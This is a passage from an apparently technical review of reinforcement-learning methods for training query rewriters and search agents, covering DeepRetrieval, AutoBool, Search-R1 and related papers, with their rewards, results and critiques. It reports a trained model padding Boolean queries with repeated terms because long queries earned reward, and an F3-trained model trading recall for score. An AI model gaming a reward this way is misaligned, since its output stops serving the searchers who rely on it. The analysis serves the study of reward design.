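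The *s3* searcher also helped with medical questions, which neither it nor Search-R1 had trained on. The documents came from Wikipedia, medical papers and textbooks. On five sets of questions, Claude 3 Haiku scored 76.6% with documents retrieved by *s3*, 74.6% with plain retrieval and 71.8% with Search-R1's documents. Jiang and colleagues think Search-R1 had overfitted to shallow habits or memorised formats. This explanation fits the results, but they do not test it directly.

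### Feedback from a ranking model

All the rewards so far require reference answers or labelled documents. *RaFe* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs neither because its feedback comes from a publicly available reranker, a model that scores how well a document matches a query and is normally used to reorder search results. The rewriter can therefore be trained on any collection of questions, including unanswered ones, but it also learns the reranker's errors.

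*QueStER* trains a similar model to rewrite queries for BM25. It used 96,000 training queries from MS MARCO, a large web-search collection, and sampled ten candidate rewrites for each. Sampling used a temperature (randomness setting) of 1.2 to make the rewrites more varied, while in testing the model chose the most probable word at each step.

Other teams combine several kinds of feedback. *MaFeRw* (2024) rewrites questions in conversations, where "How old is she?" means nothing without the earlier turns. It starts from a T5 model trained on human rewrites and then applies PPO with four scores:

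- the similarity between the rewritten query and the correct document
- how well the retrieved documents rank against the reference
- the word overlap between the reader's answer and the reference answer
- the word overlap between the rewrite and a human's rewrite

Separate reward models, trained on pairs of better and worse examples, supply the first three signals. The human rewrite is the only one of the four based on how a person read the question, while the others measure what the query retrieved.

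Some recent rewriters search more than once. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) also works on conversations, and it starts with SFT because the small model had never seen the required output format. Without SFT, most of the model's attempts were invalid and GRPO had nothing to learn from. After SFT on examples from a larger model in the same family, it could produce valid attempts, and RL then improved the queries. The model reads only the top few passages from each search, but its reward depends on the top 100 results of its final query. A relevant passage that moves from rank 90 to rank 40 can therefore raise the reward even though the model never sees it.

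*Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) applies the same setup to an assistant's memory of past conversations. GRPO trains only the rewriter, while the answering model, the retriever's embedding model and the stored memories stay frozen. Each query and memory has labels for tense, certainty, and whether it is fact or opinion, and the retriever compares these labels. A search for what the user has definitely done could then favour confirmed facts over plans.

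*Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025), like Nogueira and Cho's work, builds on the idea of using the results of a first search to improve the next query. It trains three-billion-parameter rewriters with supervised fine-tuning and then RL. Its tests include a dense retriever not used in training, which helps show whether the rewriters have learned to write good queries or only the quirks of one search engine.

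A rewriter can also be trained without RL against a live retriever. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) fine-tunes a T5-type model on example rewrites, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected rewrite. Once the pairs exist, DPO can run without a search engine.

### Rewarding a query for separating the right document from the wrong ones

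Rewriting queries is hard in specialised fields because the public and experts use different words. *Think Then Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the punishment for company internal data being stolen?" The relevant article of Chinese criminal law refers to infringing trade secrets. The rewriter first writes out some reasoning, then a query about criminal liability for obtaining trade secrets "by theft or coercion and causing major losses", which finds the article.

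Recall gives little guidance on such questions. With one relevant document, Recall@10 is 0 whether the document comes 11th or 5,000th. Li and colleagues add a contrastive reward:

contrastive reward = log( score of the right document ) − log( average score of the wrong documents )

The scores come from the frozen retriever. If one rewrite gives the right article a score of 0.8 and a sample of wrong articles an average of 0.4, the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. Another rewrite, full of general legal vocabulary, gives every article 0.9, so its reward is 0. A reward based only on similarity to the right article would be higher for the second rewrite, even though that rewrite is useless for finding the article.

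The paper derives this from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a query *q* and its right document *d*,

mutual information = average of log P(*d* given *q*) − average of log P(*d*)

The rewriter can't change the last term, which doesn't involve the query, so raising the mutual information is the same as raising the probability that the query retrieves the right document. That probability is hard to compute over a whole collection, so as a proxy, Li's team contrasts the right document with a sample of wrong ones. At the start of training, 30% of the sample are documents that BM25 scores as similar, and the rest are random. The similar share rises to 70% by the end, which makes the right document harder to distinguish.

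The total reward is

0.4 × contrast + 0.4 × recall + 0.4 × format

Here contrast is the contrastive reward mapped to between 0 and 1, which turns the two values in the example into 0.67 and 0.5. Recall and format are each 1 or 0. Finding the right document adds 0.4, while the better contrast in the example adds only 0.07. The contrast therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker. This helps GRPO when every query in a group misses, because recall gives them all the same score and the contrast still shows which one came closest.

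Li and colleagues say that the contrast also supervises the reasoning. It does so indirectly, because the retriever scores only the query and the reasoning receives credit for coming before a good query.

A second remedy for early groups in which every query is poor is to include a rewrite from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that is given both the question and the right document. Each group of eight contains one DeepSeek-R1 rewrite that retrieves the document and seven attempts by the model in training. If DeepSeek-R1 fails five times to write one, the document's own text is used instead.

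The rewriter, which has 1.5 billion weights, raised Recall@10 from 27.1% to 48.6% on 281 legal questions. On 222 medical questions, it raised Recall@10 from 43.2% to 46.5%, a gain of about seven questions. The test sets contain only questions that share fewer than 10% of their words with the right document. Rewriting has a lot of room to help on such questions, so these gains probably overstate the benefit for ordinary ones.

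In ablations on the legal questions, Recall@10 fell to 39.5% without DeepSeek-R1's rewrites and to 43.3% without the contrastive reward. Replacing the contrast with plain similarity gave 46.5%, a loss of only about six questions compared with the full method. The rewrites, which came from a stronger model that had seen the right document, apparently helped more than the new reward.

In a less comfortable medical example, a user asks what could cause a persistent low-grade fever. The rewriter adds tuberculosis and typhoid fever, which the user had not mentioned, to the query, and the target document lists both.

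### When a trained rewriter makes things worse

Other teams have reported weaker results for these methods than the original papers did. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a rewriter trained with the method from Ma's team reached a Recall@10 of 29.2% on the legal questions, two points above searching with the unaltered question. On the medical questions it reached 42.3%, slightly below the unaltered question. The *DeepRetrieval* method scored 32.4% on the legal questions and 39.2% on the medical ones.

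*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on specialised material, including a professional exam for China's securities industry. Every rewriter in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B and was paired with the same retriever and the same reader, GPT-4o-mini. The exam and finance columns give accuracy in percent, and the syllabus column gives F1.

| Rewriter | Securities exam | Course syllabuses | Finance |
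|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 42.8 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
| RL on the reader's answers | 40.4 | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| *RaFe* | 44.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Pre-training on documents, then SFT | 62.2 | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The RL rewriter, modelled on Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, did no better than the untrained model on any set, and *RaFe* did only slightly better. Systems without a rewriter often beat both, and the best of these scored 50.3, 50.8 and 49.5. However, they used different retrievers, which may account for some of the difference. Wang's team also built its own versions of the rival methods, and a team rarely tunes a competitor's method as carefully as its own.

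Still, the explanation makes sense. A user might write "my wife and I" and name a particular company, while the regulation uses the terms "immediate family members" and "State-controlled Mixed Ownership Enterprises". A rewriter that has never been exposed to the regulation's vocabulary will rarely produce it by chance, and RL can reinforce only the queries the model generates.

Wang and colleagues therefore first continue the rewriter's basic training, in which it learns to predict the next word, on the documents it will later search. They then fine-tune it on rewrites that GPT-4o produced from questions and their answers. On the exam, training on the documents alone raised accuracy from 42.8% to 48.9%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 52.6%, and the two together raised it to 62.2%, above the pass mark of 60%. Training on 100,000 tokens of documents takes about 44 seconds on a single graphics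 card.

Training on the documents hardly helped a larger Qwen model answer the exam questions without search. Its score rose from 19.6% to 20.3%. A rewriter only needs to learn roughly how the documents phrase things, and the search engine can supply the rest.

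## What happens when queries for literature search are rewarded for recall?

A systematic review gathers every study that bears on a narrow question, such as whether a drug reduces the need for blood transfusions around surgery, and draws one conclusion from all of them. The reviewers run a search, read the title and abstract of everything it returns, and discard most of it. Discarding an irrelevant study takes a few minutes, but reviewers never see the relevant studies that the search misses, and missing enough of them can change the conclusion.

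Reviewers therefore put recall first. According to *AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review typically requires 80 to 90% recall. Reviewers also want reasonable precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, because somebody has to look at every document returned.

Recall seems a natural reward for training a model to write these searches. Jiang and colleagues used it to train *DeepRetrieval* and reported a larger gain than any of the rewriters described so far. But a query can also raise its recall by returning more results, whether or not they are relevant.

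### How a Boolean query works

Reviewers mostly search with Boolean queries, which state a condition that each record either meets or fails. For the transfusion question, a short query on PubMed, a search engine for medical papers, could be:

`(desmopressin[tiab] OR DDAVP[tiab]) AND (surg*[tiab] OR Blood Transfusion[mh])`

Desmopressin is the drug, and DDAVP is another name for it. The parts work as follows:

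- `OR` admits a record that meets either condition, so adding a synonym never shortens the list of results.
- `AND` requires both sides, so adding another block never lengthens it.
- `[tiab]` looks for the word in the title or abstract.
- `surg*` matches any word that begins with those letters, such as "surgery" or "surgical".
- `[mh]` looks for a Medical Subject Heading, a label from a fixed vocabulary for indexing papers. A paper with the heading Blood Transfusion passes even if its abstract uses other words.

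A query that omits one synonym can miss most of the relevant studies. In the *DeepRetrieval* example about transfusion, which has 27 relevant studies, GPT-4o's query required "perioperative", "desmopressin" and "blood transfusion" together and found 4 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's query also accepted "surgery" for "perioperative" and "DDAVP" for "desmopressin", and it found 20. Joining everything with OR does not solve the problem either. When Jiang's team did this with the parts of the original question, none of the 27 studies appeared in the first 3,000 results, presumably because the list was so long that they were further down.

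Information specialists usually write these queries for the reviewers. According to *Automatic Boolean Query Formulation for Systematic Review Literature Search*, they draft a query, then repeatedly check its results and rewrite individual clauses, and they may not know the review's topic in depth. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) describes two ways to start. In the conceptual method, the specialist splits the question into concepts and collects synonyms for each. In the objective method, the specialist uses statistics to extract terms from a few studies that are probably relevant.

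### DeepRetrieval's training

Jiang's team started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion weights. Each question has four parts, known as PICO: the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The prompt tells the model to reason first and then write a query with AND, OR and parentheses. The system sends the query to a live search engine, either PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov, which lists clinical trials. It then computes recall over the first 3,000 results. The reward is

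reward = retrieval reward + format reward

The format reward is the usual check on the output's structure, and the retrieval reward is the recall score described earlier, which ranges from −3.5 to 5. PPO then updates the model, using a second copy of it as the value model. Training requires lists of relevant studies but no example queries. Published reviews supplied these lists for 12,801 training questions on PubMed and 5,074 on ClinicalTrials.gov.

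The main competing model was LEADS, which has seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it with supervised fine-tuning on example queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. The table gives Recall@3,000 in percent.

| Query writer | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.59 | 6.09 |
| GPT-4o | 17.59 | 16.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.94 | 18.33 |
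| LEADS (7B) | 24.68 | 32.11 |
| DeepRetrieval (3B) | 65.07 | 63.18 |
| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small model's recall about tenfold. Its final recall was 2.6 times that of LEADS on PubMed and twice that of LEADS on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Jiang and colleagues think poor example queries held LEADS back. These numbers fit that explanation, because GPT-4o helped supply the examples and its own queries found fewer than 20% of the PubMed studies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because LEADS also started from a different base model, Mistral-7B.

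### Reasoning before the query

On PubMed, four of the five untrained models compared wrote better queries when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. After RL, the version that reasoned first had higher recall than the one that answered directly, by 13 points on PubMed and 10 on ClinicalTrials.gov.

Without the reasoning step, the model's queries kept getting longer. Long queries earned rewards early in training, so the model kept adding terms, and by step 600 it was repeating "ovarian atrophy" many times in one query. Repeating a term in a Boolean query doesn't change which records match and, as with Nogueira and Cho's rewriter, recall doesn't penalise the useless words. These long queries made training and testing more than eight times slower. One test at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours, against about one hour for the models that reasoned, and Jiang's team stopped the run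 early. Stopping early probably explains only part of the gap with the reasoning models, since this version had lagged behind throughout training.

Jiang and colleagues think that reasoning helps the model explore, because considering a question in several ways produces a wider range of queries. The reasoning grew shorter from about step 50, which they attribute to the model needing less exploration once it had found a kind of query that worked. A Llama model of the same size as the Qwen model reached similar recall with shorter queries, so the same reward can lead to different kinds of queries in different models.

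### A query that DeepRetrieval learned to write

For the transfusion question, the trained model wrote:

`((DDAVP) AND (Perioperative Procedures OR Blood Transfusion OR Desmopressin OR Anticoagulant)) AND (Randomized Controlled Trial)`

The query is odd because its middle block lists the drug's own name alongside the terms for surgery and transfusion. A paper that uses both names of the drug therefore matches the first two blocks even if it never mentions surgery. Wang and colleagues note that PubMed expands some search terms automatically. If it does so for DDAVP, nearly every paper on the drug matches both blocks.

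The last block narrows the search most, though the original question didn't specify randomised trials. Reviews of treatments often rely on such trials, so a model rewarded on thousands of reviews could well learn that adding the phrase increases its reward. A specialist might add the same filter, but a reviewer who also wanted observational studies would have to read the query closely to see that it excludes many of them.

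### How much is 65% recall worth?

Recall doesn't account for irrelevant results, so a query that returns 3,000 results, including 20 of the 27 relevant transfusion studies, scores 74% even though its precision is only 0.7%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that screening roughly 90 to 170 extra documents takes five to six hours, or at least two minutes per document. At two minutes each, screening 3,000 documents would take 100 hours. Jiang's team scored literature search by recall alone, so it isn't clear from their results whether a typical learned query returns a few hundred documents or several thousand.

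The limit of 3,000 documents does discourage overly broad queries, though only crudely. When a query returns a hundred thousand documents, only the relevant ones ranked in the top 3,000 count, which is probably why the query made only of ORs did poorly.

The reward also stops increasing at 70% recall, but a reviewer needs 80 to 90%. DeepRetrieval's average recall of 65% is well short of that, although far closer than the 25% that LEADS reached.

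The reward also partly measures how well the model reproduces the earlier reviewers' searches, because they used those searches to find the studies they cited. Papers that a review cites but doesn't include in its analysis also count as relevant.

These problems apply to every row of the table, so they don't cancel DeepRetrieval's lead, but they make it hard to tell how useful the learned queries would be to someone starting a new review.

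### A reward with a price on irrelevant results

According to *QueStER*, a reward for query writing should capture efficiency as well as effectiveness. *AutoBool* tries to do this for systematic reviews, where the main resource used is the reviewer's time.

Wang and colleagues collected 65,588 systematic reviews from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text papers. They counted a study as relevant to a review only if the review cited it in its results section. They trained on the older half of the reviews and kept the newer half for testing. Their main test set contains 1,000 reviews published after 1 November 2024, because they believed that the training data for their model, Qwen3, ended in October 2024. They got that date by asking the model, which is rather weak evidence.

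The model was trained with RL rather than supervised fine-tuning because there were no good example queries to copy. Earlier collections had fewer than 200 pairs of topics and queries, and expert queries are often inconsistent. The model has four billion weights and gets only the review's title. It writes four queries per title, runs them on PubMed and learns from the results through GRPO.

The total reward has three parts. A query earns 10 points for correct formatting and loses 10 otherwise. It earns another 10 if it is valid, meaning that it has correct syntax and returns at least one document but fewer than 200,000, and loses 10 if not. The third part depends on recall *r* and precision *p*:

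retrieval reward = 10 × *r* + 10 × *r*^α × log₁₀₁(1 + 100 × *p*)

The first term rewards recall and the second rewards precision, but the factor *r*^α shrinks the precision reward when recall is low, and a larger α shrinks it more. Because of the logarithm, gains in precision count most when precision is low. Raising precision from 0% to 1% adds 15% of the reward for perfect precision, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.4%. A query that returns nothing gets a fixed reward of −20 instead of the formula's value, and one that returns only irrelevant documents gets −5.

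An invented case with 30 relevant studies shows how this differs from other rewards. A broad query returns 2,700 documents, including 27 of the relevant ones, so its recall is 0.9 and its precision 1%. A narrow query returns 75 documents, including 15 relevant ones, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision 20%. The last row uses F3, a standard score that combines recall and precision and gives recall more weight:

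F3 = 10*pr* / (9*p* + *r*)

| Reward | Broad query | Narrow query |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepRetrieval* points | 5 | 4 |
| *AutoBool*, α = 0.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| *AutoBool*, α = 1 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| *AutoBool*, α = 2 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| F3 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

*AutoBool*'s reward scores the broad query higher than the narrow one at every setting, and the gap widens as α rises. F3 instead scores the narrow query much higher. When precision is around 1%, F3 is roughly ten times the precision at almost any level of recall, so a model can raise its F3 far more by removing irrelevant results than by finding missing studies.

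F3 is a reasonable score for comparing finished queries, but it worked badly as a reward when Wang's team trained a model on it. The model's F3 score rose from 0.120 to 0.146, but its average recall fell from 70.4% to 36.6%, and the share of reviews for which it found more than 80% of the studies fell from 47.1% to 12.0%.

Searchers in other fields also have trouble with long result lists, and *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem for patents.

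### AutoBool against experts and large models

The table shows average results on three test sets. Two are older collections of medical reviews, CLEF TAR with 72 topics and Seed Collection with 40. Each row for a language model uses the prompt that gave it the highest recall, and the AutoBool rows use α = 1. OpenAI's o3 is a large reasoning model. The last column gives the percentage of reviews for which the query found more than 90% of the relevant studies.

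| Test set and query writer | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Documents returned | Reviews above 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reviews: Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.6 | 4.0 | 514 | 6.5 |
| New reviews: GPT-4o | 43.9 | 6.4 | 440 | 9.4 |
| New reviews: o3 | 68.7 | 6.1 | 552 | 31.8 |
| New reviews: AutoBool | 70.4 | 3.0 | 732 | 32.3 |
| CLEF TAR: experts | 84.6 | 2.1 | 14,327 | 79.2 |
| CLEF TAR: o3 | 74.5 | 8.8 | 663 | 40.3 |
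| CLEF TAR: AutoBool | 83.9 | 5.0 | 818 | 51.4 |
| Seed Collection: experts | 72.4 | 3.4 | 1,417 | 25.0 |
| Seed Collection: o3 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 733 | 25.0 |
| Seed Collection: AutoBool | 68.3 | 1.4 | 827 | 35.0 |

Training doubled the small model's recall on the new reviews. With the simplest prompt, which asks for a query without any reasoning, the gain was much larger, from 1.0% to 70.4%. Much of this gain came from learning the syntax. With that prompt, the untrained model wrote a valid query for only about a quarter of the reviews, even with ten attempts at each. Adding one, three or five expert queries to the prompt as examples raised the untrained model's recall to 10% at most.

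AutoBool's recall was only 1.7 points higher than o3's on the new reviews, with half the precision. Wang's team trained twelve versions, one for each combination of three values of α and four prompts, and only three of them beat o3's best recall. The table shows the best of the twelve on the same reviews, so the 1.7-point lead may be luck.

The small model is cheaper to run, but o3 cost only about $50 for all 1,000 reviews. That is five cents each, which is very little compared with the 30 or more hours that Wang and colleagues allow for the screening. They make a better argument for a small model when they point out that an organisation that can't send its work to an outside company can run AutoBool on its own computers. GPT-4o and o3 date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may also write better queries without any training.

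On CLEF TAR, AutoBool's average recall was within a point of the experts'. But the experts found more than 90% of the studies for 79% of the reviews, while AutoBool did so for 51% (last column). The other fifth of the expert queries must have done badly and pulled the experts' average down. Someone conducting a single review cares whether that search is nearly complete, and by that measure the experts were well ahead. On the Seed Collection, AutoBool exceeded 90% recall more often than the experts did, but the difference was only four of 40 reviews.

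Prompted models in earlier work balanced recall and precision differently. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) revisits such prompting and checks that each query is well formed, so that malformed queries that return nothing don't distort the scores. Its highest-recall result with o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, was 65.5% recall at 10.8% precision on CLEF TAR and 57.9% recall at 5.2% precision on the Seed Collection. Those queries would save reviewers much reading but miss more than a third of the relevant studies.

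AutoBool did best on topics with unmistakable names, such as the eye disease keratoconus, and worst on topics that depend on broad words such as "validation" and "algorithm" or technical terms such as "root canals".

### Did AutoBool really return so few documents?

Wang and colleagues say that their queries are nearly as effective as the experts' while retrieving 10 to 16 times fewer documents. In the table, the ratio is about 17 on CLEF TAR but 1.7 on the Seed Collection.

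The document counts look doubtful. In an example from the paper, on tuberculosis without symptoms in elderly people, the no-reasoning query found all 28 relevant studies but returned more than 270,000 documents, which exceeds the 200,000 limit for a valid query. One such query would add 270 to the average over 1,000 reviews, yet the averages for all the trained models are only between about 590 and 900.

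The Seed Collection figures are also hard to reconcile. AutoBool found nearly as large a share of the studies as the experts did, in a list little more than half as long. Its precision should therefore have been higher, but it was less than half the experts'. Averaging over reviews can produce such mismatches, so this doesn't prove an error.

One possible explanation is that the count stops at some maximum for each query. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026), for example, caps ranked searches at 1,000 documents to represent a fixed screening budget. If a similar cap applied here to the models but not to the experts, whose CLEF TAR queries averaged 14,327 documents, the models would save reviewers much less time than it appears, though the recall figures might be unaffected.

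### How sensitive is the result to the reward?

Without the logarithm in its reward, AutoBool's no-reasoning version reached 76.3% recall, but its F3 score fell from 0.120 to 0.043. Precision is so low that small gains in it add almost nothing to the reward without the logarithm, so the model stopped optimizing for them.

Other results are puzzling. A reward for recall alone produced lower recall, 64.2%, than the reward that also counts precision. Wang's team also changed the constants in the reward one at a time, halving and doubling the factor of 10, changing the 100 inside the logarithm to 10 and to 1,000, and weakening and strengthening each of the two penalties. Each of these eight changes cut the no-reasoning version's recall to between 39% and 55%. Changing the penalty for returning only irrelevant documents from −5 to either 0 or −10 lowered recall by about 20 points or more.

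Wang and colleagues conclude that versions without reasoning need carefully chosen constants, and they describe the variation between training runs as minor. But it would be surprising if all the original constants were so close to ideal. Runs may instead vary a lot, and the main result may come from a lucky one. Repeating each run several times would settle this. The versions that reason first were much steadier, but their recall was lower in the main comparison.

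Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, tended to get better F3 scores and slightly lower recall. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest recall, 73.8%, but its average reward sometimes collapsed during training and often didn't recover.

*AutoBool*'s finding about reasoning contradicts *DeepRetrieval*'s. In *AutoBool*, recall was 70.4% without reasoning and 54.5% with free-form reasoning, whereas in *DeepRetrieval* reasoning raised recall by 13 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trained model develops its own way of building queries, and that writing out its reasoning then interferes.

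The precision term could also have stopped AutoBool's queries from growing as DeepRetrieval's did without reasoning, but that can't be the full explanation, because the recall-only version of AutoBool still reached 64.2% without reasoning. The two teams used different base models, prompts and RL algorithms, any of which might matter. With the Llama model in *AutoBool*, reasoning made no difference (73.8% with and without it).

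### Why the recall figures can't be lined up

The recall figures for DeepRetrieval (65%), AutoBool (70%) and the experts (72 to 85%) can't be used to rank them, because the same model's recall can be two or three times as high on one test as on another. GPT-4o, which appears in both papers, had a recall of 17.6% and 19.7% with two prompts on Jiang's PubMed questions. With four prompts, its recall ranged from 25% to 44% on Wang's new reviews and from 35% to 53% on CLEF TAR.

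Some of this comes from the prompts. *DeepRetrieval*'s prompt calls for AND, OR and parentheses but gives little other guidance on PubMed. *AutoBool*'s prompts include instructions to combine synonyms, use subject headings and add wildcards, and they list the permitted field tags. Wang's team also let a model retry up to ten times when a query was invalid. A weak prompt lowers the baseline that training is compared against, so *DeepRetrieval*'s threefold lead over GPT-4o probably overstates how much training improves on a well-written prompt.

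The tasks differ too. Jiang's model receives a four-part description of the question, while Wang's receives only a title. One team counts every study that a review cited, and the other counts only those in the results section. Jiang's team looks at the first 3,000 results, while Wang's team scores the whole set that the query returns. The mix of reviews also changes the average, because it is much easier to find the relevant studies for a review with five on a rare disease than for one with fifty on a common disease.

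Even experts' queries depend on the database they run on. Some come from Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, and researchers had to translate these into PubMed's format to test them. On the Seed Collection, the experts' queries reached 72.4% recall, below the 80 to 90% that reviews are supposed to need, so a single PubMed query often falls short even when a specialist writes it.

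## How are search agents trained on whether the final answer is correct?

A search agent writes its own answers, so a single score for the answer can train both its searching and its reading. Later teams most often compare their agents with Search-R1. Jin and colleagues report different headline gains for it in different versions of their paper, and the figures here come from the fifth version.

### Thinking, searching and answering in a loop

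Search-R1 uses tags to mark where each part of its text begins and ends. Think tags enclose the model's reasoning, search tags a query, information tags the retrieved documents, and answer tags the final answer. The model writes everything except the information part, which a program adds.

The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer without a long explanation. It doesn't recommend a search strategy or ask the model to check its work, because Jin's team wanted to see what training alone would produce.

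A rollout runs as follows:

1. The model writes until it closes a search tag or an answer tag, or stops of its own accord.
2. If it has written a query, the program sends the query to the retriever and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. If it has written an answer, the rollout ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program adds a sentence telling it that its action was not correct and that it should rethink.
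5. After a search or a correction, the model continues from the lengthened text, up to a limit of four actions.

The limit is four actions, and the answer counts as one, so the model can search at most three times if it is to answer. The prompt nevertheless tells the model it can search as often as it wants. A model that uses all four actions on searches cannot answer and receives no reward.

The reward is the answer's exact-match (EM) score. Jin's team gave no reward for good formatting or for any single search.

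### A question that takes two steps

One of Jin's examples is the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" A model has to identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace. A model that Jin's team trained for comparison, with RL but without a search engine, assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Search-R1 reasoned that it had to find the singer and searched for *Curious fragrance information*. The top passage described a perfume by Britney Spears. The model then searched for *Britney Spears birthplace* and got a biography that names McComb, Mississippi. Although the biography contained the answer, the model searched once more, for *McComb, Mississippi location*, before answering "McComb, Mississippi" and receiving a reward of 1.

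Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its conclusion. But just before that search, the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is, which looks more like confusion than checking.

An attempt with two searches would also have earned a reward of 1, so the model could not learn from the reward that the third search was unnecessary.

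### Training the model only on its own words

By the end of that rollout, most of the text is Wikipedia passages. If RL trained the model on all of it, a successful attempt would teach the model to reproduce facts about perfume ingredients and the population of McComb, and a failed attempt would make the same kind of accurate text less probable.

Jin's team prevents this with retrieved-token masking. Each token *t* has an indicator *I*ₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the token came from the retriever. The quantity to maximise for one rollout is

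sum of ( *I*ₜ × clipped credit for token *t* ) ÷ sum of *I*ₜ

If the model writes 200 tokens and the retriever adds 1,000, the mask removes the 1,000 terms for retrieved tokens, five sixths of the total. The model still reads the passages and can base its next words on them. The KL penalty uses the same mask.

Without masking, the average EM of the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343, with a drop on each of the seven question sets. The three-billion-parameter model fell from 0.303 to 0.262. This smaller model did slightly better without masking on two sets, including Bamboogle, where the lead was two questions out of 125, although Jin and colleagues call the masked version consistently better.

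The technique is also useful outside RL. In *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learns to search by imitating a stronger model's attempts. Its training also skips the retrieved passages, so that the model learns to use evidence rather than memorise it.

### What Search-R1 gained

Jin's team trained the model on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and HotpotQA, where questions take multiple steps. They tested it on both and on five datasets it had not seen: TriviaQA and PopQA, which have mostly one-step questions, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, which have multi-step ones. The model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using E5, a dense retriever. Training took 500 steps, with 512 attempts per step, on eight GPUs.

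They started from Qwen2.5 base models, which were trained only to continue text, and Qwen2.5 instruct models, which were trained further to follow instructions. The table gives EM averaged over the seven sets.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 0.134 | 0.181 |
| One search with the question itself | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and search (IRCoT) | 0.181 | 0.239 |
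| Prompted search agent (Search-o1) | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 |
| RL without search (better of two versions) | 0.229 | 0.276 |
| Search-R1 from the instruct model | 0.325 | 0.385 |
| Search-R1 from the base model | 0.303 | 0.431 |

The paper's headline gains are for the better Search-R1 model of each size, 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model, or 12.7 and 5.5 points in absolute terms. The baseline is a single search using the question itself as the query. The weaker Search-R1 models had relative gains of 27% and 12%, respectively.

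The comparison with one plain search overstates Search-R1's advantage, because the plain-search model had not learned to give the short answers that EM requires. The model trained with RL but without search is a fairer baseline because it had learned this. Search-R1 beat it by 15.5 points at 7B and 9.6 points at 3B, so access to search clearly helped.

However, the experiment did not include a baseline model trained with RL to answer after one search, with the user's own question as the query. Without that baseline, the results don't show how much of the gain came from learning to write queries and how much from learning to answer briefly from what the retriever returned.

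The gains were largest on multi-step questions, where repeated searching should help most. For the 7B base model, Search-R1 raised EM on Bamboogle from 0.208 with one plain search to 0.432, but on TriviaQA only from 0.585 to 0.638. On MuSiQue, it more than tripled the score but still got four out of five questions wrong. A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 0.479 over the seven datasets.

### How the agent's searching changes during training

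In the first 100 steps, the 7B base model's responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and the reward rose slightly. After that, the reward kept rising, and the responses grew longer because the model searched more often and each search added passages to the text. Jin and colleagues plot the number of valid searches, which rises over the run.

The model gets no reward for searching itself. It presumably learned to search more because attempts with more searches ended in a correct answer more often.

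Average EM was highest with three passages per search, at 0.431, compared with 0.375 for one passage and 0.400 for five. The five-passage run learned fastest at first, but its reward later declined and became unstable. Jin's team suggests that the extra passages contained more irrelevant text, which may have taught the model that search results are often unhelpful.

The study also examined why GRPO was less stable than PPO. The 7B base model learned faster with larger groups, but its training was more likely to collapse. Average EM was 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three and 0.410 with groups of one, which amounts to the older algorithm REINFORCE. When a run collapsed, the researchers tested the last stable copy of the model, so some of these scores come from shorter training.

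### Does the agent need a reward for using the tags?

Jin's team saw no need to reward correct tags, because their trained models already used them well. Jin and several members of the team returned to the question in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They scored each attempt by correctness and format together:

| Final answer | Correct format | Wrong format |
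|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong | λ | 0 |

The weight λ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. At λ = 0.4, a wrong answer in the right format receives nearly as much reward as a right answer in the wrong format.

The format reward helped the 3B base model most, raising its average EM under PPO from 0.303 to 0.389. Its EM rose from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue and from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle. Without the format reward, its scores on these two datasets were almost exactly what one plain search achieves, so the small model had probably not learned to search more than once until the reward was added.

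In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the format reward raised the average in five of six comparisons for base models but in only three of six for instruct models, which already follow instructions fairly well. These figures are more mixed than their claim that the reward consistently improves results, particularly for base models. If λ is too large, the model can concentrate on the format at the expense of the answer.

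### Rewarding the act of searching

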